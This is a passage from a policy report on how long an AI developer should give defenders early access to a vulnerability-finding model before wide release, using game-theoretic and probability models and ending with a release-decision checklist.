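Counting flaws leaves out how many people each one affects. If the second group maintains libraries that thousands of products contain, closing 67 of its flaws could protect more people than closing 269 of the first group's. Repair also creates a temporary risk, because attackers can study a fix that is public but not yet installed. This is the situation in 84 of the 664 cases, and doubling the second group's repair rate raises that number to 101.

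### How long a wait helps

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat the release date as a game in which an AI company chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the model.

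A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes an average of 1/*p* weeks. With Mythos Preview, the probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an attacker needs about seven weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). With the older Opus 4.6, an attacker needs about 12 weeks.

The same probabilities allow a comparison of access with findings, which the paper itself doesn't make. A vendor that receives a finding can skip the search:

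| What the vendor has | Average time to a released fix |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and the finding | 7 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 and the finding | 9 weeks |
| Mythos Preview only | 10 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 only | 13 weeks |

If everyone gets Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers are ready three weeks before a vendor that has to find the flaw itself. A vendor that starts with the finding is ready at about the same time as the attackers. A vendor with only the older model, Opus 4.6, does slightly better with the finding than it would with Mythos Preview and no finding, but the difference is too small to rely on. The finding matters most to a vendor without access to Mythos Preview. If attackers also have only Opus 4.6, the finding moves that vendor from a week behind them to three weeks ahead.

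When Landolt and colleagues varied the probabilities, giving defenders early access to the model worked better than either releasing it immediately or withholding it from everyone in 80% to 95% of runs. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two. The 24-week head start cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. The speed of writing and testing patches had the most influence on whether attacks succeeded, which supports the view that repair is the limiting factor.

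The direction of this result is more reliable than the figure of 168 days. GPT-5.1 estimated the probabilities by playing five different security experts. The researchers also chose a cost of delay from the range in which a limited head start is worthwhile, and the game assumes the attacker can't get a similar model elsewhere.

Commey's model does allow for substitutes. A head start works only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release. Let *D* be the average number of days that defenders need to fix a flaw and install the fix, *A* the average number that attackers need to get an equivalent model, and *W* the length of the wait. If each event has a constant chance of happening every day, the probability that defenders finish in time is:

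A/(A + D) × (1 − e^(−W/A − W/D))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the wait never ended. The second is the chance that one side or the other has finished before the wait is over. Suppose that attackers need 200 days on average, close to Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind:

| Length of wait | Defenders need 80 days on average | Defenders need 40 days on average |
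|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 49% |
| 90 days | 57% | 78% |
| 180 days | 68% | 83% |
| No end date | 71% | 83% |

For the slower defenders, the second 90 days of delaying a model's release add much less protection than the first, and delaying beyond 180 days adds almost none. Halving the repair time and waiting 90 days protects more users than waiting forever at the original repair speed. Real vendors will do worse than the table shows during a short delay, because hardly anyone can fix a flaw and get the fix installed in the first few days. Delaying release also gives no protection against an attacker who can already buy resold access to an equivalent model.

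The wait before a model's wide release also has to fit the disclosure deadline. Under Anthropic's 30-day deadline for serious flaws, the company would publish overdue findings long before a 90-day wait ended. After that, waiting would no longer keep those flaws secret, but it would still prevent attackers from using the model to exploit them.

### A checklist for the release decision

The numbers below are starting points based on these rough models, and a developer with better data on its vendors should use that instead.

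#### Which findings to send

- Report every confirmed serious flaw that testing has turned up, even to vendors that already have this model or a competitor's.
- Then search shared code whose maintainers have neither access nor paid staff. Ask them first how many reports they can handle.
- Put flaws that the model finds in a few attempts near the front, because anyone with the released model could soon repeat those attempts.
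- Attach a reproducer and a patch that an engineer has reviewed, or offer to pay for one.
- If no maintainer answers, contact a coordinator and the largest manufacturers that ship the code. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, but Aspen Digital found little public detail on how it will check patches or rank them. Don't count a report as delivered until someone who can fix the flaw has it.

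#### How long to wait

- Start counting when the last serious report goes out, and announce the length of the wait in advance.
- Begin with about 90 days. Extend it towards 180 only if vendors are still releasing fixes at a steady rate.
- Wait less if tested safeguards block the model's cyber abilities. Be more cautious with open weights, because the developer can't withdraw them.

#### What evidence of repair to require

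- Count a flaw as fixed only when every supported version has a released fix and the reproducer no longer works on any of them. A merged patch isn't enough.
- Have the model look for another route to the same fault, and have a person review the result.
- Ask vendors with automatic updates what share of active installations has the fix. For equipment that can't be updated soon, accept a tested workaround and proof that the vendor has told the owners.
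- Choose the required share of repaired flaws before the wait begins. One silent vendor then can't block the release, and the developer can't quietly lower the standard when a competitor releases a model.

#### When waiting stops helping

- Run the best open-weight models on the software that contains the remaining secret flaws, without hints. If they find most of the flaws, a longer wait will hide very little.
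- Look at the fixes from the past month. If there were hardly any, spend money on repair instead of adding more time.
- If the only flaws left belong to vendors that won't fix them, publish workarounds and give users time to apply them before the release.
- If useful defenders are still waiting for admission, admit them before extending the wait for everyone else.
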